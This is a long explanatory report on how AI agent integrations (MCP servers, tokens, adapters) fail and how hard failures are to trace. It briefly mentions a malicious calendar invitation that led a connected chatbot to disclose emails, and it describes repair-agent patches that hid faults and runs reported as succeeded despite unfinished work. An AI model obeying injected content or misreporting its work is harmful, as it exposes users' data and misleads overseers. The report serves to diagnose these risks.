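# Integration complexity as a security and troubleshooting risk in AI agent deployments

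## What is an integration, and why do AI agents accumulate so many?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by choosing and making calls to other software. An integration is a working connection between an agent and another system, including the code, credentials, permissions and data format that the connection depends on. For example, when a customer's delivery is late, an agent with integrations to the company's email, order records and carrier accounts can find the parcel, rebook it and send a reply, whereas a chatbot alone can only draft the reply.

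Integrations make an agent useful to a business, but each one adds a place where a fault can start and go undetected, and a way for an attacker to reach data or stop work. Integration complexity is the burden that builds up as these connections multiply. The vendor that builds or sells the deployment usually decides how the connections work, and the client that buys it deals with the results. Neither controls the suppliers that run the connected services.

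### From a sentence to a database and back

A hypothetical drinks wholesaler uses an agent to handle orders. A clerk types "raise order 4417 from 40 cases to 60" into the host application, the program the agent runs in.

The model cannot act on the order system directly. It produces text, and the host application has to tell it which actions that text can trigger. Each action that an integration offers the agent, such as "send email" or "update order", is called a tool. Integrations usually provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for offering tools to AI applications. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes MCP as the predominant standard for agent tools. The program that offers the order system's tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

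The host application asks the server for its list of tools. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each entry has a name, a schema of the inputs it expects, and normally a plain-language description. The model receives these entries with the clerk's sentence, selects "update order", and fills in the order number and the new quantity. The documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require a particular screen or button for doing so.

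The host application then sends the call with an access token, a stored credential that lets one service act in another without a password. Most tokens come from a standard procedure called OAuth. The token's permission scope lists what it allows, such as reading and editing orders but not deleting them. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for this server, is still valid and covers the request. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, if the scope is too narrow, the server refuses the call and names the missing permission. The host application can then request a token with a wider scope and try again. It requests the new permission along with all those it requested before, so scopes tend to widen, and nothing in this exchange narrows them.

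If the check succeeds, the server translates the call into a command for the order system and sends it, usually with a separate credential that it keeps for that system. The quantity in the database changes from 40 to 60. The result goes back to the model, which generates a reply to the clerk confirming that the order is now 60 cases. If the command had failed, perhaps for lack of stock, the error message would have come back the same way, and the model might have adjusted its inputs and called again. The clerk's eight-word request has passed through a host application, a model, an MCP server and an order system, and has used two credentials.

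For this one system, the wholesaler has taken on:

- code, which somebody must update when the order system or the protocol changes;
- a credential, which typically works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone revokes it;
- permissions, possibly wider than the task needs;
- a data format, including such details as whether "60" means cases or bottles;
- a text description of every tool, which the model reads and which can alter the agent's behaviour with no change to the code;
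- in most cases an outside operator, who can change the service, suspend it or suffer a break-in.

A custom integration is one that a developer writes for a single deployment or client. A connector is a ready-made integration that a user or administrator switches on from a directory. Privacy International explains in *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* that switching on a connector takes two separate steps. The user first connects the service, then permits the agent to use particular tools over that connection, such as "retrieve events" but not "edit event" on a calendar. Privacy International compares the second step to an app permission on a phone and warns that the first requires full access to the connected service. This isn't always true, because a supplier can offer tokens with a narrow scope. But if the supplier offers only a broad token, the token keeps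 its broad access even when the user unticks a tool in the host application.

### The arithmetic of a shared standard

AI applications could call outside services before MCP. OpenAI ran a store of ChatGPT plugins from 2023 until April 2024, and developers wrote their own connections for everything else. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* argued for a standard on the grounds that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

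Connecting M applications to N systems without a shared protocol takes up to M×N custom integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The number can be lower because some applications have no use for some systems. With a shared protocol, each application and each system implements the protocol once, which makes M+N implementations. Three agents and twelve systems would need 15 implementations instead of 36 custom integrations. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers, describes this as a classic M×N problem in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). Programmers had already met the same problem when connecting code editors to programming languages, and *What is LSP?* describes a common protocol as the solution there too.

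The count is correct, but M+N is smaller than M×N only when (M−1)(N−1) is greater than 1. A wholesaler with one agent and twelve systems would have 12 pieces of work without the standard and 13 with it. The wholesaler saves work when others have already done some of it, for example if the carrier and the accounting firm have published MCP servers that anyone can use.

Nor does the standard reduce the number of connections in operation. Three agents that each use twelve systems still have 36 live connections, each with its own access and permissions to look after. If anything the number goes up, because each connection is now cheap. In the notes for the protocol's July release, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with comments from its partners, a Microsoft vice president credits MCP with taking the company's agent-building platform "from dozens of integrations to thousands".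 (Whether standard connections are also safer ones is a separate question.)

A good deal of work also stays with each deployment. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. MCP fixes the messages that pass between the application and the server. It does not fix where an application keeps its list of servers, whether it asks a person before acting, or what it records, and developers have filled these gaps in different ways:

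| What the standard leaves open | What Majeed and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Where the list of servers lives | 85.2% use a file, but the most common file name appears in only 30.7% of those |
| The code that talks to servers | 18.9% wrote their own instead of using an official kit |
| Approval by a person | 37.2% hold a tool call until the user allows it |
| Switching servers or tools on and off | 77.2% offer some control |
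| Logging | 90.8% record at least part of the activity |

One application in five had neither an approval step nor an on/off control. The sample consists of open-source projects, about a fifth of them tools for developers, so the percentages may not hold for commercial products. But the gaps in the standard are the same for all applications. One result is that a program that audits which MCP servers an application depends on cannot determine in advance which file to open.

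Credentials take up most of the remaining effort. According to the Model Context Protocol project's July notes, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. In the Stack Overflow interview, Soria Parra explains that OAuth mostly assumes the two sides know each other beforehand, while MCP is meant to let any application connect to any server. Developers also have to adapt a general tool to a particular business, because no protocol can determine whether this wholesaler's agent may edit an order after the warehouse has packed it.

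### Why the connections pile up

Integrations begin as requests to connect an agent to another system. Soria Parra traces the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the annoyance of copying text into an AI application and copying the answers out again, and a client with a working agent soon has a similar complaint about any system the agent can't yet access. Requests also shape the protocol itself. In November 2026 the MCP project explained that it had started work on file transfer because the subject kept coming up in customer discussions. Until that work is finished, developers who want an agent to save a PDF to cloud storage have to devise their own conventions.

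Meeting such requests used to take a programmer some time. Anthropic's 2024 announcement promoted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its model at the time, as quick at building MCP servers, and developers have since used AI tools to build them. Stein searched the first month of each public server's code history for signs of AI coding tools, such as a line naming one as co-author, and found them in 6% of the servers new in January 2025 and 62% of those new in February 2026. The real share is probably higher, because the search misses AI use that left no label in the code history.

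A connector requires no programming at all. An administrator can add a service from the growing directories in ChatGPT or Claude by signing in to that service.

People have little incentive to remove integrations. The person who asks for an integration benefits from it, but removing one saves no visible work and may break a task that a colleague relies on. An unused integration therefore stays unless the client makes someone responsible for removing it. Privacy International describes similar behavior on a smaller scale in users who tire of permission screens and tick the box that always grants access. Nobody in this literature has counted how many of a typical deployment's integrations are unused, so the claim that they are neglected is an inference from these incentives.

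One limit on the number of integrations was the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, because tool descriptions take up room in it. According to ShiftMag's *MCP Co-Creator Explains Why MCP Needs More Than the Protocol to Scale*, listing the available tools can fill more than 20% of that window, and the model chooses among them unreliably when there are too many. Soria Parra recommends progressive discovery, in which the model sees tools only as it needs them. This is sensible engineering, but it also removes a symptom that might have warned a client that it had connected too many tools.

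### What agents are equipped to do

The best public evidence on scale comes from Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Stein collected MCP servers that developers had published on GitHub and the server registry Smithery between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model removed entries that were not working servers or did not state their tools, leaving 19,388 of 73,338 candidates. Those servers offered 177,436 tools, about 36 times as many as in January 2025. Each server had nine tools on average, so twelve integrations of average size would give an agent roughly 110 possible actions.

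Stein used an AI model to sort the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled 100 tools each and agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Over the sixteen months, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

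"Use" here means downloads. When each tool is counted once instead, only 36% are action tools, and about half only read. Download figures exist for 3,854 of the servers, and Stein treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so the data do not show which tools an agent went on to call. The data also exclude connectors that people switch on inside products such as Claude, and they are heavily skewed towards programmers, with software and IT servers accounting for 90% of downloads. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. For a business such as the wholesaler, the direction of change is better evidence than the 65%. The total of 177,436 is a lower bound because it excludes private and custom integrations.

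### The wholesaler's twelve integrations

The wholesaler's agent began with the order system and grew to twelve integrations, one request at a time. The last three columns of the table show whether each integration brings in text that outsiders write, holds customer records, or can send data out of the company.

| Integration | What the agent does with it | Outsiders' text | Customer records | Carries data out |
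|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads orders and questions, sends replies | yes | yes | yes |
| Support tickets | Reads complaints, answers them | yes | yes | yes |
| Web search | Looks up products and addresses | yes | – | yes |
| Carrier tracking | Reads delivery status and drivers' notes | yes | – | – |
| Customer database | Finds contacts and agreed terms | – | yes | – |
| Order system | Creates and changes orders | – | yes | – |
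| Accounts | Checks invoices and unpaid balances | – | yes | – |
| File store | Fetches price lists and templates | – | – | – |
| Team chat | Alerts staff to problems | – | – | – |
| Inventory | Checks and reserves stock | – | – | – |
| Calendar | Books delivery slots | – | – | – |
| Payments | Issues refunds | – | – | – |

Web search counts as a way out because the search terms leave the company, and an agent could put a customer's details in them. The payments integration has no mark in any column, but it can move money, so an empty row does not mean an integration is harmless.

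Several of the blanks depend on this wholesaler's setup. Only staff can add to its file store and team chat, its refunds go only to the card that paid, and its calendar accepts no outside invitations. A client with an open calendar would have to mark the calendar row too. Privacy International describes a demonstration in which a security researcher used a malicious calendar invitation to get a connected chatbot to disclose emails.

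## What goes wrong at the connections, and why does it stay hidden?

The simplest fault at a connection is an outage, when the service on the other side stops responding. If each of the wholesaler's twelve integrations is available with probability p, and outages occur independently, the probability that all n integrations needed for a task are up is p^n. For twelve integrations at 99.9%, this is 0.999^12, or 98.8%. In a 720-hour month, at least one of the twelve is therefore down for about 8.6 hours, compared with 0.7 hours for any single integration.

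| Availability of each integration | Hours down per month, 1 needed | 3 needed | 12 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 99.5% | 3.6 | 10.7 | 42.0 |

An outage blocks a task only if the task uses that integration. Finding a late parcel might use three of the twelve integrations, so at 99.9% uptime each, the clerk loses 2.2 hours a month rather than 8.6.

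Outages often overlap, because several services may share a cloud host or a login service. Overlap reduces the number of hours in which something is down, so the 8.6 hours a month calculated for independent services is close to the worst case on that measure. But assuming independence understates how many services can fail at once. Twelve independent services would practically never all fail together. If all twelve need the same login service, and that service is available 99.9% of the time, they could all be unusable for 0.7 hours every month. During that time all twelve integrations would produce errors, although none of them is faulty. If the 99.9% for each service leaves out the login service, the task depends on thirteen services, and the 8.6 hours become 9.3.

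The formula also counts only whether a service responds. An integration can go wrong even when the service is working normally, and two studies from 2026 have catalogued such faults.

### Where developers find the faults

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied faults that appear while an MCP server is running. They began with 473 actively maintained server repositories on GitHub, picked the 200 with the most reported faults, and searched their discussions for terms specific to MCP. They then read 2,016 threads by hand and kept the 833 that described a confirmed runtime fault, which came from at most 177 repositories. Two researchers independently labelled every thread and built a taxonomy from the labels, with 11 categories, 27 subcategories and 73 specific fault types.

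Tool faults, in which a server incorrectly declares a tool, runs it or passes on its result, make up 23.0% of the threads. Mismatches between the declared data format and the actual data account for 17.6%, and faults in settings and stored state for 17.2%. Faults in the message format and transport are less common. Most of the faults therefore arise in the parts that the standard leaves to each developer.

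The team also surveyed 55 server developers, out of about 1,200 invited. Of these, 73% had met faults in running tools and 67% had met faults in passing on the results. The abstract states that the average developer had met 20 of the 27 subcategories, but the survey table averages 44%, which is about 12. (The questionnaire listed 45 items before the team merged them, and 44% of 45 is 20, so this may be where the number comes from.)

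*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looks more broadly at the faults developers meet while building and setting up servers. The researchers gathered closed issues from 279 repositories that use MCP's Python SDK. They used a language model to pick out the bug reports, then narrowed 3,282 of these to 407 that concerned MCP, using clustering and a keyword search. They labelled the 407 by hand but could not establish a cause for 24. They gave the other 383 a total of 419 labels, because some issues involved two faults.

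| Where the fault arises | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 32% | A tool's declared inputs differ from what its code accepts |
| Between the server and the host application | 29% | The host application starts the server with a wrong path or setting |
| Between the server and the machine it runs on | 27% | A required library is missing or has the wrong version |
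| Documentation | 7% | The setup guide contains a broken configuration |
| Ordinary programming | 5% | A typing error in the code |

Both studies count reports about public code, and Owotogbe and colleagues deliberately chose repositories with many faults, so neither study shows how often integrations fail in a business. Both also leave out defects in the host application's own code. Their scopes differ too, because Owotogbe and colleagues set aside 489 threads about build and environment errors, many of which would belong in the third row of the table. Only about one in eight of the bug reports in Taraghi's sample concerned MCP. The studies give better evidence of where faults occur. In both, faults cluster where one program relies on an assumption about another, for example that a field is never empty or that a file is in a certain folder.

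This means diagnosis takes more discussion. Taraghi and colleagues compared the MCP faults with 339 other bugs from the same projects and found slightly more comments per participant, but no more participants and little difference in the time to a fix. They suggest the extra comments arise because maintainers often cannot see the user's settings, credentials and logs, and have to ask for them one at a time.

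### Errors returned as ordinary text

Suppose the warehouse has already packed order 4417, and the order system rejects an increase to 60 cases. The MCP server should flag the result as an error so that other software can recognise the failure without interpreting the text. A faulty server instead returns "order locked" as an ordinary result, and the host application records a completed call. The model can then detect the failure only from the text. If the text is vague or empty, the agent may tell the clerk that the order is now 60 cases.

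Owotogbe and colleagues found servers that returned valid success responses after the tool had failed. They compare this to "gray failure" in large computer systems, where a system appears healthy while it delivers poor service. Taraghi and colleagues found five issues in which a tool logged an operation as successful even though it had not had the intended effect. This count may be too low, because people can report only the faults they notice.

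An error that reaches the model may still not help it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines the error text in 150 widely used servers. Half of the suggested next steps depend on something about the caller that the server cannot see. For credential errors, nearly every suggested step requires a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. An agent that can only call tools can't do any of these things, and it can't wait either. Replacing "Wait before retrying." with the name of the call to repeat raised recovery after rate-limit errors from 6% to 88%, with about one extra tool call.

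### Fields that an adapter drops or duplicates

Many developers build their host application on an agent framework, a library that manages the model and its tools. The framework's adapter converts each MCP result into the framework's own format. An MCP result can carry the same data both as text and as structuredContent, a separate object with named fields. The protocol recommends including the text copy to support older software. The adapter's developers have to decide which copy reaches the model.

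An update to the wholesaler's accounts server could put a customer's current credit status, "on hold", in structuredContent, while a bug leaves the old status, "good standing", in the text. The adapter passes on only the text, so the agent accepts a large order on credit. The fault stays hidden until somebody compares the server's structured output with the agent's transcript, because the output contains the correct status and the transcript shows a reasonable decision based on the status the agent received.

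*Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026) tested this step by sending 18 prepared results through four Python frameworks. One result contained the decision "deny" in its structured object and "allow" in its text. With the default settings of OpenAI's framework, a program reading the model-facing output got "allow". With the framework's structured-output setting turned on, it got "deny". An optional setting in LangChain's adapter passed on both the object and the text, so the contradiction was at least visible.

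The frameworks also differed in ordinary cases. Google's passed all four tests of whether structured data stayed in its own field. OpenAI's and LangChain's each passed one in the data they prepared for the model, and Microsoft's passed none because it converted the structured object to text. The error flag can disappear in the same way. OpenAI's framework kept the flag for the application's code but left it out of what it prepared for the model, so an error the server had marked correctly appeared there as ordinary text.

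These tests were strict, used artificial data and did not involve a language model. A model can often read a value from text, so a failed test does not mean that an agent would have made a mistake. But reading from text can also introduce errors. Across 96 recorded outputs, a program that could also read the text recovered the right answer 74 times, compared with 49 for a stricter program that could not. It also returned five wrong values, while the stricter program returned none, and it returned nine values for fields that the original result did not contain, compared with two. A server's developer cannot know which form of the data will reach the model, a problem that Patodiya points out is on the MCP maintainers' roadmap.

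### Retries that repeat an action

A timeout doesn't show whether the action took place. Suppose the wholesaler's agent issues a refund that the payment system needs 20 seconds to process. After 15 seconds the host application stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model. The payment system receives no cancellation, so it completes the refund. The model calls the tool again, and the customer receives the money twice. The payment log contains two valid refunds, and the only error on record is a timeout that the retry seems to have fixed.

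Owotogbe and colleagues document timeout and cancellation faults that could lead a retry to duplicate a payment or order. In one project, a fixed 15-second limit cut off an operation that needed longer. In another, a command to stop a running stream had no effect. Among the developers they surveyed, 44% had encountered timeout faults and 29% had encountered cancellation faults. But neither taxonomy describes a duplicated payment or order, so that step is an inference from how retries work.

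Whether repeating a call does harm depends on the tool. Setting an order to 60 cases twice leaves it at 60, but adding 20 cases twice to an order of 40 brings it to 80. Payment systems commonly accept an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the system recognise and ignore a repeat. This works only if the integration sends the same key both times, and it may treat a model's second attempt as a new request and give it a new key. An error message that tells the agent which call to repeat is therefore helpful when a stock lookup hits a rate limit, but dangerous when a refund times out.

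### Plausible answers in place of a missing tool

Sometimes a connection problem produces no failed call. One morning the inventory server starts slowly, so its tools are missing from the list the model receives. A clerk asks whether 60 cases are in stock. The model has no list of the tools it should have, so it cannot detect that any are missing. The agent searches the email instead, finds a week-old message that mentions 75 cases, and answers yes. The clerk sees a normal reply, and a log of tool calls shows only a successful email search.

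Taraghi and colleagues found 19 issues in which a tool existed in the server's code but did not reach users in a usable form. Of the developers who rated this kind of fault, 32% called it critical, the highest share for any kind in the survey. A supplier's update can also remove an existing tool. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a related case in which a server that stores notes for AI applications returned an empty result for requests with an underscore in the address, even though matching notes existed. A model cannot distinguish such a result from one where there were no matching notes.

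It is unknown how often agents fill the gap with a plausible answer. The two taxonomies classify server faults but don't measure how agents respond to them.

A run can be marked as successful even when a connection has failed. In its documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, a coding agent that can also use connectors, Anthropic explains that the status describes "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work". "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Missing connector tools, blocked network requests and unfinished work appear only in the run's transcript. A client that checks only the status could therefore see a month of successes from an agent whose inventory tool was missing throughout. Archiving the session of a successful run also changes its status to "Cancelled". The feature is still in preview, and other vendors may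 define success differently.

### Symptoms in the wrong place

When a fault does produce an error, the error may appear some distance from the cause. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 146 real defects in software that uses language models and describes several of this kind.

When users of the agent program evo.ninja asked "what can you do?", it ran a web search instead of describing itself. The developers had never written a prompt for questions about the program itself, and adding one solved the problem. The error had looked like a fault in the code that chooses which sub-agent handles a request.

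A bug in AutoGen, an agent framework, caused the code that handled tool results to add an empty "tool_responses" field to the request when there were no results. The model supplier's API rejected the field as unexpected, and the error trace led to the line that called the supplier rather than to the code that added the field.

AutoGen Studio, a related program, failed to start because a library was missing. The developers had left it out of the configuration file that lists what the program needs. Error traces do not normally include that file, and this one led through a series of correct files that load one another.

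Tan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't tell us how common misleading symptoms are. But they show why restarting or replacing the component that reports an error may not fix the problem. In the wholesaler's case, an error from the carrier's service could come from an empty field that the order integration passed along two steps earlier.

### How developers and AI agents repair the faults

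Once someone has found the cause, the repair is usually small. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, found verified fixes for 221 of their 407 MCP issues. The median fix changed two files and 59 lines, and the median time from report to fix was about 50 hours. A few fixes were far larger, and one changed 121 files.

The researchers could classify 197 of the fixes. Of these, about 22% corrected how a server starts or the environment it runs in, 16% how a tool runs, 15% how a server describes or registers its tools, and 14% the documentation. The most common single change, correcting a tool's declared inputs and outputs, made up only 15 of the 197, so vendors have no standard repair they could apply everywhere.

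The same study tested whether an AI agent could repair such faults. Its benchmark contained 60 real faults from 25 repositories, none of them among the 221. For each fault, the repair agent received the faulty code and a description based on the original report. A separate program, the evaluator, then checked whether the repaired software behaved correctly.

| System | Solved at first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
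|---|---|---|
| Repair agent with MCP tools and evaluator feedback, GPT-5.4-mini | 34 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Simpler agent without either, GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Repair agent with MCP tools and evaluator feedback, GPT-4.1-mini | 15 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

GPT-5.4-mini is a small, inexpensive model, and a repair that succeeded on the first attempt cost about $0.13 in model fees. The large gap between the two models suggests that a stronger model would solve more.

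The conditions were favourable in other ways, though. Someone had already noticed and reported every fault, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can find a hidden one. The repair agent could also submit a patch to the evaluator, read why it failed and try again within the same attempt. Half of its 34 first-attempt successes needed at least one such correction. A business with a faulty integration rarely has a program that can check a fix against the correct behaviour.

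The agent was weakest at configuration. On its first attempt, it solved 32 of the 48 tasks that the evaluator checked by running the code, but only 2 of the 12 checked by inspecting configuration and package files. In one failed repair, the agent updated the required Python version in several files but missed another, which left the project with contradictory requirements.

Some of the failed patches removed the symptom but created a less noticeable fault. In one case, the agent deleted a background function that interfered with a server's incoming messages. This stopped the interference, but the server could no longer shut down when the program that had launched it ended. In another case, the agent stopped routine status messages from leaking into the server's output, but also removed the error message about a missing library. The evaluator rejected both patches, but a client who checked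 only whether the original problem was gone would probably have accepted them.

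## How reliably can the cause of a failure be found?

The repair tests began with faults that someone had already reported and described. In a running deployment, a clerk usually has only a bad outcome, such as a wrong delivery, and somebody has to work back from it to the connection that failed. Failure attribution means finding the component and step that caused a task to fail. It uses a trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls during one task.

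On most current benchmarks, the best automatic methods identify the right component in about half to two-thirds of failures. They identify the exact step in a fifth to a half of failures, and do worst on long traces.

### Which step counts as the cause

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the problem formally. At each step t, one component aₜ receives an input xₜ and produces an output yₜ. The trace lists these records in order. A component can be a separate agent or a part of a single agent, such as its planner or the module that calls tools. The decisive step, t*, is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

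t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

The responsible component is the one that acted at step t*.

An early mistake does not meet this definition if a later component can still correct it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent records an emailed order for 60 bottles as 60 cases at step 2. At step 5, a checking component compares the record with the email before the order goes through. If the checker misses the error, Chen and colleagues' rule makes step 5 decisive and the checker responsible, because the task could still have succeeded until then. Taken literally, the formula would rarely select an early step, because a model might detect almost any mistake later. Applying the rule therefore depends on which component was supposed to catch the error.

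The rules in other benchmarks would select step 2. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) selects the earliest decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selects the earliest error that contributed to the failure and that no later step repaired. A vendor and a supplier who dispute a failure could therefore read the same trace correctly and still blame different components, unless they agree on a rule beforehand.

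### What full traces add

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from three agent systems. They collected 380 traces on public tasks, of which 220 ended in failure.

| System | How it works | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent edits software | 44 |

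Three people with at least a year's experience of building such systems labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. They first worked independently, then discussed every trace that any of them had marked as uncertain until all three agreed, and finally reviewed samples of each other's labels. Krippendorff's alpha for their first-round agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. According to the paper, the three also divided the traces among themselves in that round, so it is unclear how many traces had labels from more than one person when the researchers calculated these scores.

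The researchers then tested whether a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, could reproduce the labels. The best static method, meaning one that works only from the recorded trace, was an agent that could list all outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer. The researchers also removed parts of the trace to see what the agent needed:

| What the agent could read | Correct component | Correct step |
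|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The abstract reports that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%", which is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Even with the full trace, the agent named the wrong step in seven out of ten failures.

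The agent also had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without this information, its accuracy fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step. A clerk who complains about a wrong delivery can supply some of it, but nobody supplies it when a failure goes unnoticed.

Re-running the system helped a little more. The agent proposed up to three suspect steps and, for each, what the output should have been. The researchers replayed the task up to the suspect step, changed its input to steer the component away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 33% for identifying the step and 67% for the component, or 28% and 61% without the correct answer. They stopped after three steps because many failures came from flaws in the system's design, so correcting one step often wasn't enough to complete the task. A successful replay is therefore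 evidence that the step caused problems in the next few steps, but it doesn't prove that fixing the step would have completed the task.

About half of the failures began in components that dealt with the outside world or carried out concrete operations, such as browsing websites or editing code. Errors near the start were especially hard to trace in Magentic-One, where the methods found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the traces but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until a much later step fails because of it.

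### Newer models and longer traces

Research on automatic attribution took shape in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems, mostly as records of what the agents produced. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Automatic methods identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in at most 14.2%. Chen and colleagues later judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from outputs alone, so perfect accuracy was probably impossible.

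Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models on Who&When traces with a simple prompt. On the short traces, which average about nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that caused the failure in 52% of cases and Opus 5 in 51%. On the long traces, both found it in 36%, and Opus 5 named the right agent in 82%. But the long-trace percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 long traces were tested, so a single answer would change a score by 3.6 points.

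The traces in LongRCA are closer in length to the work that businesses now give agents. Its 1,140 failed traces average 156 steps, and in the median trace 48 steps follow the decisive error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compares nine methods on all 1,140 traces, using two inexpensive models. The table shows four of the methods. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, roughly three-quarters of an English word.

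| Method | Exact step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tokens per trace | Exact step, GLM-5.3-Flash | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one prompt | 1.40% | 52,800 | 1.05% | 52,300 |
| One step at a time | 7.63% | 950,000 | 8.33% | 367,800 |
| RAFFLES, which judges and rechecks in a loop | 18.33% | 215,900 | 21.75% | 212,300 |
| CoLFA | 21.84% | 22,400 | 23.60% | 22,000 |

CoLFA, Luo and colleagues' method, works backwards from the final result. It follows distinctive values, such as an identifier that recurs in several steps, and handoffs between agents. The model then receives detailed records of the linked steps and a short outline of everything else. This suits business tasks, in which an order number often passes through every system involved. With either model, CoLFA identified the responsible component in about 52% of the traces.

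The comparison omits the method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues published with LongRCA. Using an earlier DeepSeek model, it found the exact step in 24.1% of the traces and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a subset of 200 traces, it found the exact step in 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, so stronger models help with long traces too, though not by much. On the full set, it identified the responsible component in 51.1% of traces, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the component most often responsible in each type of task.

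People also disagree about the cause of failure in long traces. LongRCA's annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. When two of them labelled the same trace, they chose the same component 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 traces, partly because some remained ambiguous. A tool that doesn't pick the official step may therefore have picked one that a trained person would consider correct.

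*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) helps to explain the automatic methods' errors. It describes "downstream contamination", in which the consequences of an error look more suspicious than the error itself. In one trace, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the later steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to select one of those failed attempts instead of the original mistake. The paper's method, SOAP, passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. On the short Who&When traces, this raised accuracy from 39% to 48%.

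SOAP also did well on two parts of TraceElephant with the inputs removed, scoring 43% on Captain-Agent and 30% on Magentic-One. The best static method in the original study had full traces, but not the correct answers, and scored 25% and 26%. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better analysis can make up for some missing data. SOAP needs a collection of earlier failures and some labelled examples for tuning. A vendor with many similar deployments could gather these more easily than a single client.

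Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the failing step in 48% of the short traces, compared with 14% for the model's own best answers. They conclude that small models hold information about the failure that their answers do not express. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not, which may explain part of the gap.

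### How far the benchmarks resemble a business

The cause of a failure is easier to find when developers fix the order of work in advance. On platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n, a user builds a workflow by connecting nodes that each perform one function, such as calling a model or an outside tool. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, studied 443 failures from these platforms. Their system uses a language model to write checkable rules for each node, such as a requirement that a travel plan stay within budget. It then ranks the nodes by how many rules they broke and how early they ran.

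It found the responsible node in 84.4% of the failures, compared with 79.6% for a rival method based on replay. A node is comparable to a component, so the fair comparison is with the 66% from TraceElephant rather than the 30%. It also checked proposed repairs before running them and caught 84.6% of the bad ones. The bad repairs it missed typically involved the model's limitations or calls to external tools, which can fail in ways that appear only when the workflow runs.

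The benchmarks that measure how well the exact step of a failure can be found use public tasks, such as research questions, travel planning and software bugs. For each benchmark, researchers ran the agent system themselves and could record all of it. None of the benchmarks tested an agent system connected to a company's email, orders and payments, with a different supplier for each integration.

The labels also leave out suppliers. In LongRCA, the responsible role must be one of the roles in the agent system, so a failure caused by a carrier's faulty service is assigned to whichever role called the service or misread its reply. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also excluded infrastructure runs, which they did not count as completed attempts at a task, so the benchmark probably contains few outages or expired credentials. Every trace in these collections is known to come from a failed task, whereas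 many of the connection faults described earlier produce an apparently normal result. Accuracy on failures that cross several suppliers has not been measured, and I expect it to be lower than these scores.

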